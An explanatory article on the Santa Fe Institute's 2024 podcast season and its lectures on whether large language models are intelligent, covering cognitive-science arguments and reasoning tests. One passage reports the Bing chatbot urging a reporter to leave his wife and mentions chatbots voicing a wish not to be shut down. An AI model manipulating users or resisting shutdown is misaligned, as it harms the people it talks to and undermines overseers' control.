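# The Santa Fe Institute's Complexity podcast season on the nature of intelligence and its public lectures on AI

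## The podcast season, the lectures and the courses

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is a private, not-for-profit research centre in New Mexico, founded in 1984. Its scientists study complex systems, such as economies, ecosystems and brains, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts alone. In autumn 2024, a six-episode season of the institute's podcast, *Complexity*, examined what intelligence is and whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have it. Much of the discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then used to generate text. The speakers use ChatGPT and Claude as examples. SFI has also covered AI in free public lectures at a Santa Fe theatre and in free courses on its website Complexity Explorer.

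The season's hosts are Abha Eli Phoboo, SFI's director of communications, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and professor at the institute. Mitchell was teaching mathematics at a New York high school when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which Douglas Hofstadter asks how intelligence can arise from parts that have none. The book led her to AI. She tracked Hofstadter down and wrote a doctorate with him on how people make analogies and how a machine might. She finished in 1990, during one of the field's slumps, and she recalls in Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6* that people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

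### The season

*Complexity* began in October 2019 as a series of long conversations, which Michael Garfield hosted alone until he left with episode 106 in June 2023. Phoboo relaunched it in January 2024 with a new format, in which a member of SFI's faculty picks each season's topic and co-hosts six episodes on it with her. Chris Kempes co-hosted the first season, "The Physics of Life", and Mitchell co-hosted the second. She announced it in a newsletter post, *Podcast on "The Nature of Intelligence"* (2024), and described it as a challenge unlike any she had taken on before.

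Mitchell did it because she wanted cognitive scientists on the air. She thought that people at the big AI companies and laboratories had been getting most of the attention, and that the conversation lacked an account of the intelligence they were trying to build. The companies say they are aiming for human-level intelligence. Cognitive scientists have spent about a century trying to work out what human intelligence is, and Mitchell thinks their ideas of it are very different from those of the people leading the race to build it.

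The guest list follows from that aim. The Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence* page gives the question for each episode, and the *Complexity* podcast listing dates the later episodes two weeks apart.

| Episode | Date in 2024 | Question | Guests and their fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 September | What does it mean to call anything intelligent? | Alison Gopnik (psychology), John Krakauer (neurology) |
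| 2 | about 9 October | Can language and thought exist without each other? | Evelina Fedorenko (neuroscience), Steve Piantadosi (psychology), Gary Lupyan (psychology) |
| 3 | about 23 October | What kind of intelligence is an LLM? | Tomer Ullman (psychology), Murray Shanahan (cognitive robotics) |
| 4 | 6 November | Would AI that learned as babies do come closer to human intelligence? | Linda Smith (psychology), Michael Frank (psychology) |
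| 5 | 20 November | What does it mean when an LLM passes a test made for people? | Erica Cartmill (anthropology, cognitive science), Ellie Pavlick (computer science) |
| 6 | 4 December | Where does AI stand, and where should it go? | Melanie Mitchell, with Phoboo as interviewer |

The final episode is a plain 44-minute interview. Episode 3 is more of an edited programme, in which the hosts cut together remote recordings of their guests and link them with narration. Ullman and Shanahan differ in it, but each answers the hosts, and neither gets to challenge the other.

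Shanahan is the only guest whose introduction mentions a job at an AI company. In *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 3*, he introduces himself as professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London and principal research scientist at Google DeepMind. The hosts present other industry views secondhand. For instance, they report the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that large neural networks learn a world model (an internal, compressed representation of how the world works), and then ask the guests about it. This choice of guests is reasonable given what Mitchell wanted, but it makes the season a better guide to how cognitive scientists saw LLMs in 2024 than to the best case the builders of LLMs could have made.

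SFI does not appear to have released another season since. In June 2026, the interview with Mitchell was still the newest episode in the feeds.

### Lectures and courses

The lectures started earlier and have gone on longer. SFI holds its community lectures at the Lensic Performing Arts Center, a theatre in Santa Fe. Tickets are free, and in recent years SFI has also streamed the talks on YouTube and kept the recordings. These are the ones that deal most directly with AI:

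| Date | Lecture | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2019 | Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans | Melanie Mitchell |
| 18 October 2023 | Taming the Swarm: Towards Collective Artificial Intelligence | Radhika Nagpal |
| 15 November 2023 | The Future of Artificial Intelligence | Melanie Mitchell |
| 4 June 2024 | Just Machine Learning | Tina Eliassi-Rad |
| 22 July 2025 | Whom Do We Trust? How AI Is (Re)Shaping Our Interactions Today | Gillian Tett |
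| 16 September 2025 | Machining the Ghost: Ideating in the Age of AI | Dan Rockmore |
| 21 October 2025 | Transmission Versus Truth: What Will It Take to Make an AI as Smart as a 4-Year-Old? | Alison Gopnik |
| 23 June 2026 | The Beautiful Engineering of Us: From Neurons to Collective Minds | Thalia Wheatley |

Mitchell's 2019 talk shares its title with the book she had just published. According to the summary in Santa Fe Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the talk would cover the field's "recent stunning achievements and its surprising failures", the ethics of using AI across society, and the prospects for giving computers humanlike qualities. She gave it three years before ChatGPT came out, so it records how AI looked before LLMs reached the public. SFI cancelled the July 2023 date for her second lecture and held it that November.

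Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, spoke about how to govern generative AI when people treat it as an expert, according to the abstract of Santa Fe Institute's *Just Machine Learning* (2024). Rockmore, a mathematician and computer scientist at Dartmouth College, discussed how the same tools affect the way people come up with ideas. Santa Fe Institute's *Machining the Ghost* (2025) places generative AI in a long line of cognitive tools and raises the question of whether it could replace its inventors. For other speakers, AI was only part of the topic. Princeton University (2023) describes Nagpal's talk as covering army ants and self-assembling robots as well as AI. Wheatley, a neuroscientist at Dartmouth, argued that human intelligence belongs more to groups of interacting people than to single brains, and turned to machines only at the end, according to Santa Fe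 Institute's *The Beautiful Engineering of Us* (2026).

Complexity Explorer has two items on AI, and the show notes for Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 1* link to both. The first, Complexity Explorer's *Artificial Intelligence*, is a lecture by Mitchell rather than a course, and its summary matches that of her 2019 talk almost word for word. It suits anyone who could follow a public lecture. The second, Complexity Explorer's *Fundamentals of Machine Learning*, is a tutorial by Brendan Tracey and Artemy Kolchinsky, who apply machine learning to scientific problems. It is for people who have heard a lot about machine learning but have only a vague idea of how it works. In Complexity Explorer's *What's so special about Fundamentals of Machine Learning?* (2018), an interview published that January, shortly before the tutorial, Kolchinsky explains that the tutorial grew out of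 a half-day SFI workshop for people without a scientific background. It covers the general principles of learning from data and dates from a time when few people outside the field had heard of language models.

SFI does not appear to have added an AI course since. The courses Complexity Explorer announced in August 2025 and January 2026 were returning ones, on computation in complex systems and on data analysis for the humanities.

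SFI gives only one audience figure, and it is for a different course. Mitchell's "Introduction to Complexity" drew over 7,000 students in 2013, its first year, according to Complexity Explorer. The number of people who heard the podcast season is unknown.

### How an LLM works

Nearly everything the guests argue about starts from the fact that LLMs produce text by next-token prediction, which means choosing the next word or word fragment (a "token") from the text so far. Episode 3 explains this with the unfinished sentence "I like ice cream in the ...". The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, higher for "summer" than for "fall" and very low for "book".

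Those probabilities come from training. The model receives text written by people, mostly from the internet, and predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to make the token that came next more probable. After a vast number of these changes, the weights reflect many statistical regularities of human writing.

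To generate text, the system runs the trained network on a prompt, picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. If it picks "summer", for example, the next prediction starts from "I like ice cream in the summer". It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. The hosts demonstrated this by asking ChatGPT for episodes of their own podcast. Every episode it listed was made up, including "The Emergence of Collective Intelligence" with David Krakauer, SFI's president, and a talk on scaling laws with the biologist and computer scientist Melanie Moses. Phoboo found the titles very plausible.

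Shanahan thinks that treating an LLM as a large version of a phone's autocomplete badly underrates how hard prediction can be. In his example, the text is a conversation in which two chess masters call out their moves, and the next word is a move by Garry Kasparov. The right continuation is then a very good chess move, and to guess it well, Shanahan says, a system would have to simulate Kasparov, or at least a chess master. Predicting the next word can be this hard because people write about everything they can do, and predicting the writing can take as much skill as doing what it describes.

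The argument is sound, but it only covers what *perfect* prediction would require. A real model only has to do better on average than it did before, and it could do that in easier ways, such as reproducing a famous opening from memory or producing a move that merely looks like chess. Researchers have to test a given model to find out how much of the demanding kind of prediction it has learned. Shanahan goes on to say that the same model can do something astonishing and then give an answer too daft for a toddler.

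The hosts also describe only the first stage of training. Companies then train their models on people's ratings of answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems in areas such as mathematics or programming. A finished chatbot still produces one token at a time, but its output no longer depends only on what was likely in the original text.

### "Intelligence" as a suitcase word

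Mitchell questions the word "intelligence" before considering whether such a system has it. She calls it a "suitcase word", AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word packed with a jumble of things, some related and some not. On this view, intelligence covers a set of capabilities and ways of being. It may not be a quantity that one can have more or less of, in which case there would be no single "human level" for a machine to reach.

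She still has a favourite item in the suitcase: generalization, the ability to use what you know in a new situation without retraining on vast numbers of examples. Her example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It plays superbly, but it would need complete retraining to learn another game, and its knowledge of Go would not help.

The word "understanding" is treated the same way. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota once asked when AI would crash "the barrier of meaning", and Mitchell liked the phrase enough to run SFI workshops under that name. The participants came from many fields and disagreed about what understanding is. Their criteria for saying that a machine understands included abstraction, the ability to predict what will happen in the world, and the ability to explain its own thinking. A system could meet one of these criteria and fail another.

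This explains much of the disagreement in the season. Two guests can agree on what an LLM does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they have different abilities in mind. Human abilities do go together to some extent, since SAT and IQ scores correlate with general reasoning skills in the people who take the tests. But according to SFI's summary of episode 5, the assumption that abilities go together breaks down outside our species. Nobody can assume that an LLM with a high score also has the other abilities that a person with that score would usually have.

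Gopnik goes further than Mitchell. She opens the abstract of her 2025 lecture (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) by denying that general intelligence exists, whether artificial or natural. She argues that there are several intelligences, which trade off against one another. Childhood is for exploring and finding out what is true, adulthood for exploiting what one knows to gather resources, and old age for caring and passing on culture. If she is right, asking for more intelligence in general makes little sense, because getting better at one kind means getting worse at another.

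### The workshops on the nature of intelligence

A month before the season began, Mitchell and John Krakauer, the neurologist from episode 1, had started a slower attempt to work out what "intelligence" means. They planned six closed meetings at SFI over three years, with scholars from neuroscience, psychology, linguistics, philosophy and AI. Mitchell contrasts the meetings with machine learning research, where new papers appear every day and few people stop to ask what the field is trying to do.

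The first meeting ran from 19 to 23 August 2024. The Santa Fe Institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024) reports that participants discussed how deliberate thinking differs from reflex, language from thought, and competence at a task from comprehension of it. They also discussed how to test LLMs in a scientifically sound way. Krakauer hoped for general principles because science now has so many kinds of intelligent behaviour to compare. Mitchell was more cautious, saying the meeting had brought out the areas where people disagree and the ideas that someone needs to work out precisely.

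The third meeting, from 31 March to 2 April 2026, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of the largest AI companies. Mitchell had already complained on the podcast that these companies define AGI differently. Google DeepMind, she said, defines it as a system that does all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, which leaves out the body as if it were separable from the mind. OpenAI defines it as a system that does all economically valuable tasks, and she wondered whether raising a child would count. She suspected that AGI would be "defined into existence", with companies revising the definition until some system met it.

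The group looked at whether such definitions are coherent and how far they overlap with what cognitive scientists study. Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports agreement on a modest point, that the idea of intelligence in many discussions of AGI is not necessarily the one that people who study natural intelligence focus on. This finding is about the vocabularies of two research communities. It leaves open what the machines can do, and a company could accept it without changing its plans.

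The participants intend to write a position paper together. It is not among the academic papers listed on Mitchell's website, although the list already includes work for the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The closest paper on the list is *Large Language Models and Emergence*, which she published in 2026 with John and David Krakauer. It examines how emergence, the complex-systems idea that a whole can behave in ways its parts do not, applies to LLMs. Under the original plan of six meetings in three years, the workshops would run until the summer of 2027.

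## Can a system that learns from text be intelligent?

### LLMs as cultural technology

Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an LLM is smart. In the first episode, she compared it to asking whether the library of the University of California, Berkeley, is smarter than she is. The library holds more information than she does, but it makes no sense to rank the two on one scale. She calls LLMs a cultural technology, a tool that passes on what people already know. Shalizi (2025), a statistician who has worked with her on the idea, defines the term more exactly. He says that anything passed from one mind to another has to take an external form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and that a cultural technology changes this step. He thinks LLMs do this, as writing, printing and sound recording did.

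Gopnik uses the folk tale of stone soup to argue that an LLM's abilities depend on what people contribute. Hungry visitors reach a village where nobody will share food, so they boil three stones in a pot. They say the soup is good but would be better with a carrot or an onion, and that they added a chicken when they made it for the king. The villagers bring all of these and then marvel at a soup made from stones. In Gopnik's version, the stones are next-token prediction, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) and the transformer (the network design behind LLMs). People add everything they have put on the internet, their ratings of the model's answers, and the carefully worded prompts that get good answers. The computer scientists then announce that their algorithms alone produced intelligence.

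In the 2025 *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extend the comparison from libraries to markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes more facts about production than any buyer could follow, and government statistics similarly summarize a population. Both are "lossy", meaning that they discard detail that nobody can recover from the summary. An LLM is a lossy summary of human writing that people can also use to rework that writing, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

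The article also makes testable claims. Large models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. More data and computing power will not turn them into intelligent agents, because agents act on the world, build models of it and revise those models as evidence comes in. Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle do all this, since brains do, but thought existing systems were very far from it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) keep this view in *AI as social technology*, describing LLMs as "no more than" compressed summaries of their training text, adjusted to seem natural and carry out more complex tasks.

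I think the weak point is inferring what a system can do from the source of its knowledge. A physicist also learned nearly everything she knows from other people, and we can't tell from that what she can do with it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses the argument of Farrell and colleagues alongside evidence that AI systems also produce new things, from game strategies to scientific results. Its main example is "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and it had learned the move by playing against itself. AlphaGo is not an LLM, but the reinforcement learning stage of LLM training is partly similar. When a program checks the LLM's solutions during that stage, the LLM learns from the program's feedback as well as from text that people wrote.

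Cartmill, who compares the minds of apes and children, also doubts that an LLM is an individual. In *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 5*, she calls it a collective because it reflects collective knowledge. She finds a parrot or an orangutan easier to interpret because, however different its mind is from hers, it has a self that was born, has a continuous life and will die. Mitchell took this to mean that an LLM might have a collective kind of intelligence. Gopnik, who compares LLMs to libraries, would not attribute such intelligence to a library.

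### Shanahan's role players

Shanahan is interested in what the philosopher Aaron Sloman called the space of possible minds, which includes people, other animals and any AI that might one day have a mind. He told the Santa Fe Institute's hosts that an LLM is an "exotic mind-like entity" and admitted that he used "mind-like" partly as a hedge.

He is more definite about belief. If someone tells you there is a cat in the other room, you can go and look, and change your mind if there isn't one. Shanahan thinks this ability to check and correct ourselves against reality is the basis for using the word "belief" at all. A user can persuade an LLM to change its answer, but the LLM can't go and look for itself. He made this point in 2024 about "today's large language models, and especially simple ones".

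He prefers to describe an LLM as playing a character who has beliefs. His example is an actor playing an AI scientist in an improvised scene. Another actor asks whether the scientist has heard of the researcher Murray Shanahan, and he says yes. Asked what Shanahan has written, he remembers one real book, *Embodiment and the Inner Life*. He can't think of another, but the scene has to go on, so he makes up a second title. An LLM that invents a reference is doing much the same, because it keeps playing a knowledgeable speaker after its information runs out.

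The same description applies to chatbots that talk about being conscious or not wanting to be shut down. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The reporter had asked it to imagine its "shadow self", and Mitchell thinks the chatbot drew on the many science fiction stories about rebellious machines in its training data.

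Mitchell asked whether this was the same move Alan Turing made in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether one could pass for a person in conversation. Shanahan said his position was different because he still compares the performance with a genuine case, that of humans. It matters if he falls over and hurts himself, but not if an LLM says that it has. For some purposes the difference disappears, though, since a person swindled by a chatbot loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

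The analogy leaves out the fact that the actor knows which title he remembered and which he invented. Calling an LLM's output role play doesn't settle whether anything inside the model marks that difference, which is an empirical question.

### Ullman's mountain

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, separates how a system learns from what it ends up knowing. He thinks three views of LLMs are wrong. Some people in AI have said that LLMs learn as children do. Others say that LLMs and children learn differently but end up with the same knowledge. A third, more relaxed view is that they end up with different but equally good knowledge.

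He uses multiplication as an example because nobody is puzzled about how it works. He thinks LLMs have learned "something much dumber", a sort of fuzzy matching that succeeds only when the numbers resemble ones in the training data. He suspects that what they have learned about physical objects and people's minds is similar, though he adds that he could be wrong.

Mitchell pointed out that some LLMs could already do any multiplication correctly by writing and running a short Python program. This doesn't refute Ullman, since the network itself still hasn't learned to multiply. But people use calculators too, and the network and the program together multiply correctly. Ullman's argument about the summit is much stronger against a bare network than against a network with tools.

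### Krakauer on intelligence and thinking

On John Krakauer's account, a machine could be intelligent without thinking. Before you raise your arm to press a lift button, your calf muscle contracts, because otherwise the weight of the arm would tip you over. You don't decide to do this or notice it. Krakauer still calls it intelligent, because it serves a goal and adapts to circumstances. He describes it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension".

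Comprehension came later in evolution and greatly widened what people could do, because understanding the world let them manipulate it. An Arctic fox trots across the ice very well without wondering what ice is made of, but people did start to wonder. Krakauer places common sense between reflex and theory. It mixes innate knowledge, learning and a little quick reasoning, and we recombine these thousands of times a day.

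He says that thinking in the full sense means feeling your own computations, as when you work on a maths problem and notice with dismay that you are stuck. He can't see what it would mean for a computer to feel pain, thirst or grief, and if thinking needs feeling, a computer will never think deliberately. He spoke about a friend whose brother had just been shot dead, and said he found it "slightly enraging" when people treat such grief as a side computation that engineers will soon solve.

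Mitchell said afterwards that most people in AI would disagree. The conclusion follows only if a computer can't feel. Krakauer supports that premise by saying he can't imagine what it would be like, though he doesn't present this as proof. He also concedes that competence alone may be enough for many problems, and that comprehension may turn out to be a great trick that isn't needed.

### Language and thought in the brain

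Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has the best evidence that language and thought are different things, which she describes in the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 2*. If they were the same, a machine that had mastered language would have mastered thought. She uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows which parts of the brain are active during a task. Volunteers read or hear sentences, then nonsense that resembles speech. The regions that respond more to the sentences are each volunteer's language system. Finding it takes about five minutes, and it was in the same place in people she scanned again ten years later. She then gives the volunteers addition problems or pattern puzzles. The language regions hardly respond, and a separate system handles these tasks.

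A second kind of evidence comes from stroke patients with global aphasia, who have lost almost the whole language system and can't get any meaning from a sentence. Some of them still reason well. Researchers test this by explaining tasks without words and having the patients judge, with a thumb up or down, whether a mathematical expression is well formed.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language and thought can each survive without the other. Piantadosi told the hosts that Fedorenko's arguments had convinced him. He found the result surprising, because language might have been so hard that mastering it would take all of human reasoning. He still thinks language plays a large part in learning. Chess or mathematics would probably be very hard to learn without it, he said, and specialist vocabularies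 let people think thoughts that would otherwise be too clumsy.

Lupyan goes further and thinks language is more a cause of human intelligence than a result of it. Lupyan and Bergen (2015) compare people with monkeys that gather coconuts. A trainer has to train the monkey bit by bit but can tell a person the goal in a few seconds. Lupyan objects to the stroke evidence because most of the patients were older and had used language all their lives. Even if they don't need language during the task, it may have shaped the brain they use for it.

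Fedorenko replied by citing people who are born deaf and grow up where nobody signs. They invent only a basic system of gestures, and the lack of language does them terrible harm. Yet some have learned mathematics, so a full language isn't strictly necessary for such learning. These cases don't show how much language usually contributes, and neither do the scans, because they are of adults whose abilities have already formed.

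Fluent language is poor evidence that an LLM can think. But a network trained to predict text may learn some reasoning as well as grammar, because text contains proofs, plans and explanations. It need not separate language from reasoning the way human brains do.

### How much meaning is in text

Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks much of the argument about LLMs is really about distributional semantics, the idea that the words around a word are a good guide to its meaning. "Dog", "puppy" and "Dalmatian" appear near similar words, and so do "zebra" and "elephant". With enough text, a program can place words close together or far apart along many dimensions at once. One dimension might separate pets from zoo animals and another carnivores from herbivores. This approach went further than people expected. Still, Pavlick says, a model trained only on text can capture how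 "cat" relates to other words but couldn't point to a cat.

Two points from the second episode suggest that the gap is smaller than it sounds. People blind from birth, whom Lupyan's laboratory has studied, know a surprising amount about the visual world, and much of that knowledge is present in the structure of language. Piantadosi asks us to imagine shoes made from dried eggplant skins. Nobody has seen such shoes, but everyone accepts that they would be shoes. The concept of a shoe therefore depends more on relations and uses, which text is full of, than on any particular object. Blind people do have bodies and other senses, so their case shows how much language can add to experience, but not that it can replace it.

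In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, answered whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. According to Mitchell, half said it could and half said it couldn't. Pavlick leaned towards saying it could, and found the claim almost trivial if understanding can come in degrees. But she doesn't think the debate is scientific yet. Researchers would first have to find out what happens when people understand, then what LLMs do differently, and then whether the differences matter.

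Mitchell and David Krakauer had already discussed this split in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. They describe three possibilities. It may be a category error to say the models understand, because they connect words only with other words and not with experience. The models may instead form concepts like ours without any experience. Or they may have no such concepts, but hold so many statistical correlations that these do the same job, perhaps in ways people can't follow. Mitchell and Krakauer don't choose between them. They want a science that recognizes different kinds of understanding and works out what each is good for, which leaves room for the second summit that Ullman rejects.

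### What children learn from

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, quantifies the difference between a child and a model.

| Learner | Words of language |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old child | about 60 million, a fairly high estimate |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 | 500 billion |
| Newest models in 2024 | at least 10 trillion |

GPT-3 therefore learned from over 8,000 times as many words as the child, and the newest models from more than 160,000 times as many. This is strong evidence that children learn more efficiently, but much weaker evidence about what the models can eventually learn, since a less efficient learner can still reach the same level with more data.

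Children also learn from what they see and touch, but Frank doesn't think this settles the matter. Adding pictures to the commercial models of 2024 had not fixed their mistakes about the physical world. His laboratory also trained models on video from cameras worn on children's heads, but more video didn't improve the models much. The video shows much the same things day after day, like one dog and one toy truck. A child who has met one or two dogs can recognize others, but the models couldn't. Frank lists several possible reasons for this difference, including having a body, being taught by other people, and being born with some concepts of objects and agents, but he doesn't know which is right.

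Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University and a pioneer of these recordings, thinks the answer is in the data. In the first three months, the scene in front of a baby changes very slowly, which helps the baby learn edges, contrast and faces. Later, the view depends on what the baby can do. Crawling babies see few faces and many knees, and adults get their attention by putting hands and objects in front of them. Smith and others tested whether the order matters by training networks on 400 million images from babies' first year. Networks that received the images in order of age later learned names for objects and actions better than those that received them in reversed or shuffled order.

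That result is useful because it concerns machines as well as babies. Together with Frank's result, it suggests that a child's data helps when the order is right, but isn't enough to make a network generalize like a child. Smith also points out that what a child does next depends on what the child knows now, so the learner keeps producing the data it needs, which a recording can't do. Gopnik makes a similar point about her one-year-old grandson, who tried a xylophone with each end of the mallet and then with his hand. She has been working with computer scientists at Berkeley on systems that get a reward for curiosity.

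### Bodies, energy and checking the world

Mitchell thinks acting in the world shapes human intelligence very deeply, and that AI researchers have tried to do without it since the field began. In the final episode she said this approach can only go so far, though she conceded that almost unlimited data and computing power might bring a machine close to what people know. But if a system has to train on everything anyone has ever written, and needs new nuclear plants to run, she said, "you're just doing it wrong". People need very little energy by comparison. Within ten years, she expected methods that use less data and power, and perhaps AI systems with bodies.

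The systems of late 2026 have weakened part of this case. The leading models work as agents that look at images, search the web, and write and run programs. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and corrects the mistake is checking a claim against something outside itself. Shanahan's remark that LLMs can't go and look was fair for a chatbot in 2024, but it doesn't fit these agents, which could find his cat with a camera in the other room. Training has also changed. When a model learns from the results of its own attempts, its data depends on what it can already do, which is some of what Smith said was missing.

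The resemblance to a child is still limited. Most agents act on files and websites, where trying again is easy and the result is usually clear, and few ever handle physical objects. An agent's weights also normally stay fixed while it works, so what it discovers lasts only as long as its notes or the conversation. If Mitchell is right that bodily experience matters, agents should fall short more in physical tasks and in judging unfamiliar physical situations than in programming or mathematics.

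Her energy argument is about engineering and the environment. A system that needed a lot of energy to become intelligent would still be intelligent. The comparison with people is also complicated, because each child has to learn everything from scratch, while one trained model can serve millions of users. But each use also takes energy, and spreading the energy used in training across many users doesn't reduce that.

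## How to tell whether a model reasons or matches patterns

### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a child has theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and use that to predict their actions. Ullman describes it in the Santa Fe Institute's *What kind of intelligence is an LLM?*, the season's third episode. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a cupboard. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where the ball is and where Sally will look for it. A child who understands false beliefs says the ball is in the cupboard but Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it.

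According to Ullman, an early ChatGPT model passed this test but failed when people changed the names to Muhammad and Christopher. By 2024, newer models could pass with new names and objects, and people were comparing their scores with those of six- or nine-year-olds. Ullman said the models still failed after other small changes that adults handle easily.

Ullman suspects that the models have something like a lookup table. A program that has only stored the answer to 5 × 5 will return 25 but fail on 628 × 375. The story of Sally and Anne is among the most cited examples in developmental psychology, so it appears with its answer many times in a model's training data. Ullman doubts that the model has learned to reason backwards from people's actions to the beliefs and goals that would explain them.

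Changing the details is a good way to test this suspicion, and the result can either support or weaken it. A table covering every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 80 billion billion entries, so a system that reliably multiplies such numbers can't be using one. Similarly, the more an experimenter varies the story, the less a stored answer can explain a model's success. Ullman admitted that his case was getting harder to make, but said that even if a model passed, he would still suspect that it only had a better table. That goes too far, because the test has little use if no set of answers could change his mind.

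Developers complain that critics keep changing what counts as understanding, and Ullman sympathizes. Critics say that a system must understand a picture to write a caption for it. Developers then train a system on a huge number of captioned photos, it scores 98%, and the critics say that this isn't what they meant. Ullman defends the critics by pointing out that when a picture shows children eating a frisbee, the system still captions it as children playing with one. He also complains that developers respond to each failure by training on it, like someone adding the answer to 5 × 6 to a multiplication table. Both complaints are fair. Critics could say in advance which changes a model should be able to handle, and developers could test on changes that nobody used in training.

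### Exam scores and elephants

Pavlick thinks researchers evaluate LLMs badly, mostly with whatever tests are convenient. In the fifth episode, *How do we assess intelligence?*, she recalls that she and her husband used to try each other's multiple-choice exams without having studied the subject. "All of the above" is right more often than chance, and answers containing "always" or "never" are usually wrong. She thinks a model could combine many such clues and get a very high score, perhaps a perfect one.

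People also learn to take tests, and Pavlick doesn't rule out that LLMs are more like us than we want to admit. But universities know from long experience what else a person with a good score can do, and nobody has this experience with neural networks. Pavlick thinks that whether a network's score means the same thing as a person's depends entirely on how the network got it.

Mitchell gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. An AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It also did well on the same questions without the diagrams, because something in the wording gave the answers away.

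Tests can also miss an ability. Cartmill describes how elephants that started too far apart to hear one another would arrive at the same tree at the same time, and people wondered whether they had planned it. Then researchers set their recording equipment to much lower frequencies and found that the elephants were making low rumbles. The rumbles travel through the ground, and elephants kilometres away sense them with special cells in the pads of their feet. Researchers had missed the rumbles because they had tested only for sounds people can hear.

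Cartmill doesn't think LLMs have a theory of mind, but she says it's not simple to show that they don't. She has spent a lot of time arguing that chimpanzees have one, and she notices that people who resist that idea readily accept that an LLM has one because it can answer questions in words.

### Letter strings

The puzzles that Mitchell has worked on since the 1980s need much less background knowledge. In the season's final episode, *AI's changing seasons*, she asks Phoboo one of them: if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Phoboo says ijl, but at least two other answers are possible.

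| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| ijl | Replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet |
| ijd | Replace the last letter with d |
| ijk | Replace c with d, which changes nothing here because ijk has no c |

All three rules fit the example, so logic alone doesn't make one answer correct. People generally choose ijl because its rule doesn't depend on the particular letters and works for other strings. The puzzle therefore tests whether a solver abstracts the way people do.

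In 2023, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter-string problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested whether this result depended on the familiar alphabet. They made two new alphabets out of symbols and 28 by shuffling 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. If e and m swap places, for example, the letter after l is e, so replacing the last letter of ijkl with its successor gives ijke. They gave the problems to 136 people and three models, and showed the alphabet with every problem.

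People got 75% right, against 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with the shuffled alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did worse with the shuffled ones. About 39% of the human errors in a sample followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's.

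In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) suspected that the models' problem was counting. A solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and LLMs were known to count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. They hadn't explained the rules or told it to use code for this.

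This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule. But Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 almost always could. It seems to have had trouble finding the next letter while also solving the puzzle, which is a weakness but not a complete lack of analogical reasoning.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) later added harder letter strings and other kinds of puzzle. People also did badly on the harder strings, and the difference between people and models narrowed. In number grids with one missing entry, the models did much worse when the missing entry was no longer in the bottom right corner, while people did as well as before. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. All these results are for models that came before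 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

### ARC and ConceptARC

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to need only knowledge that people have from birth or learn very early, such as what an object is, how to compare small quantities, and basic geometry. The puzzles test few-shot generalization, which means grasping a rule from one to three examples and applying it to a new case.

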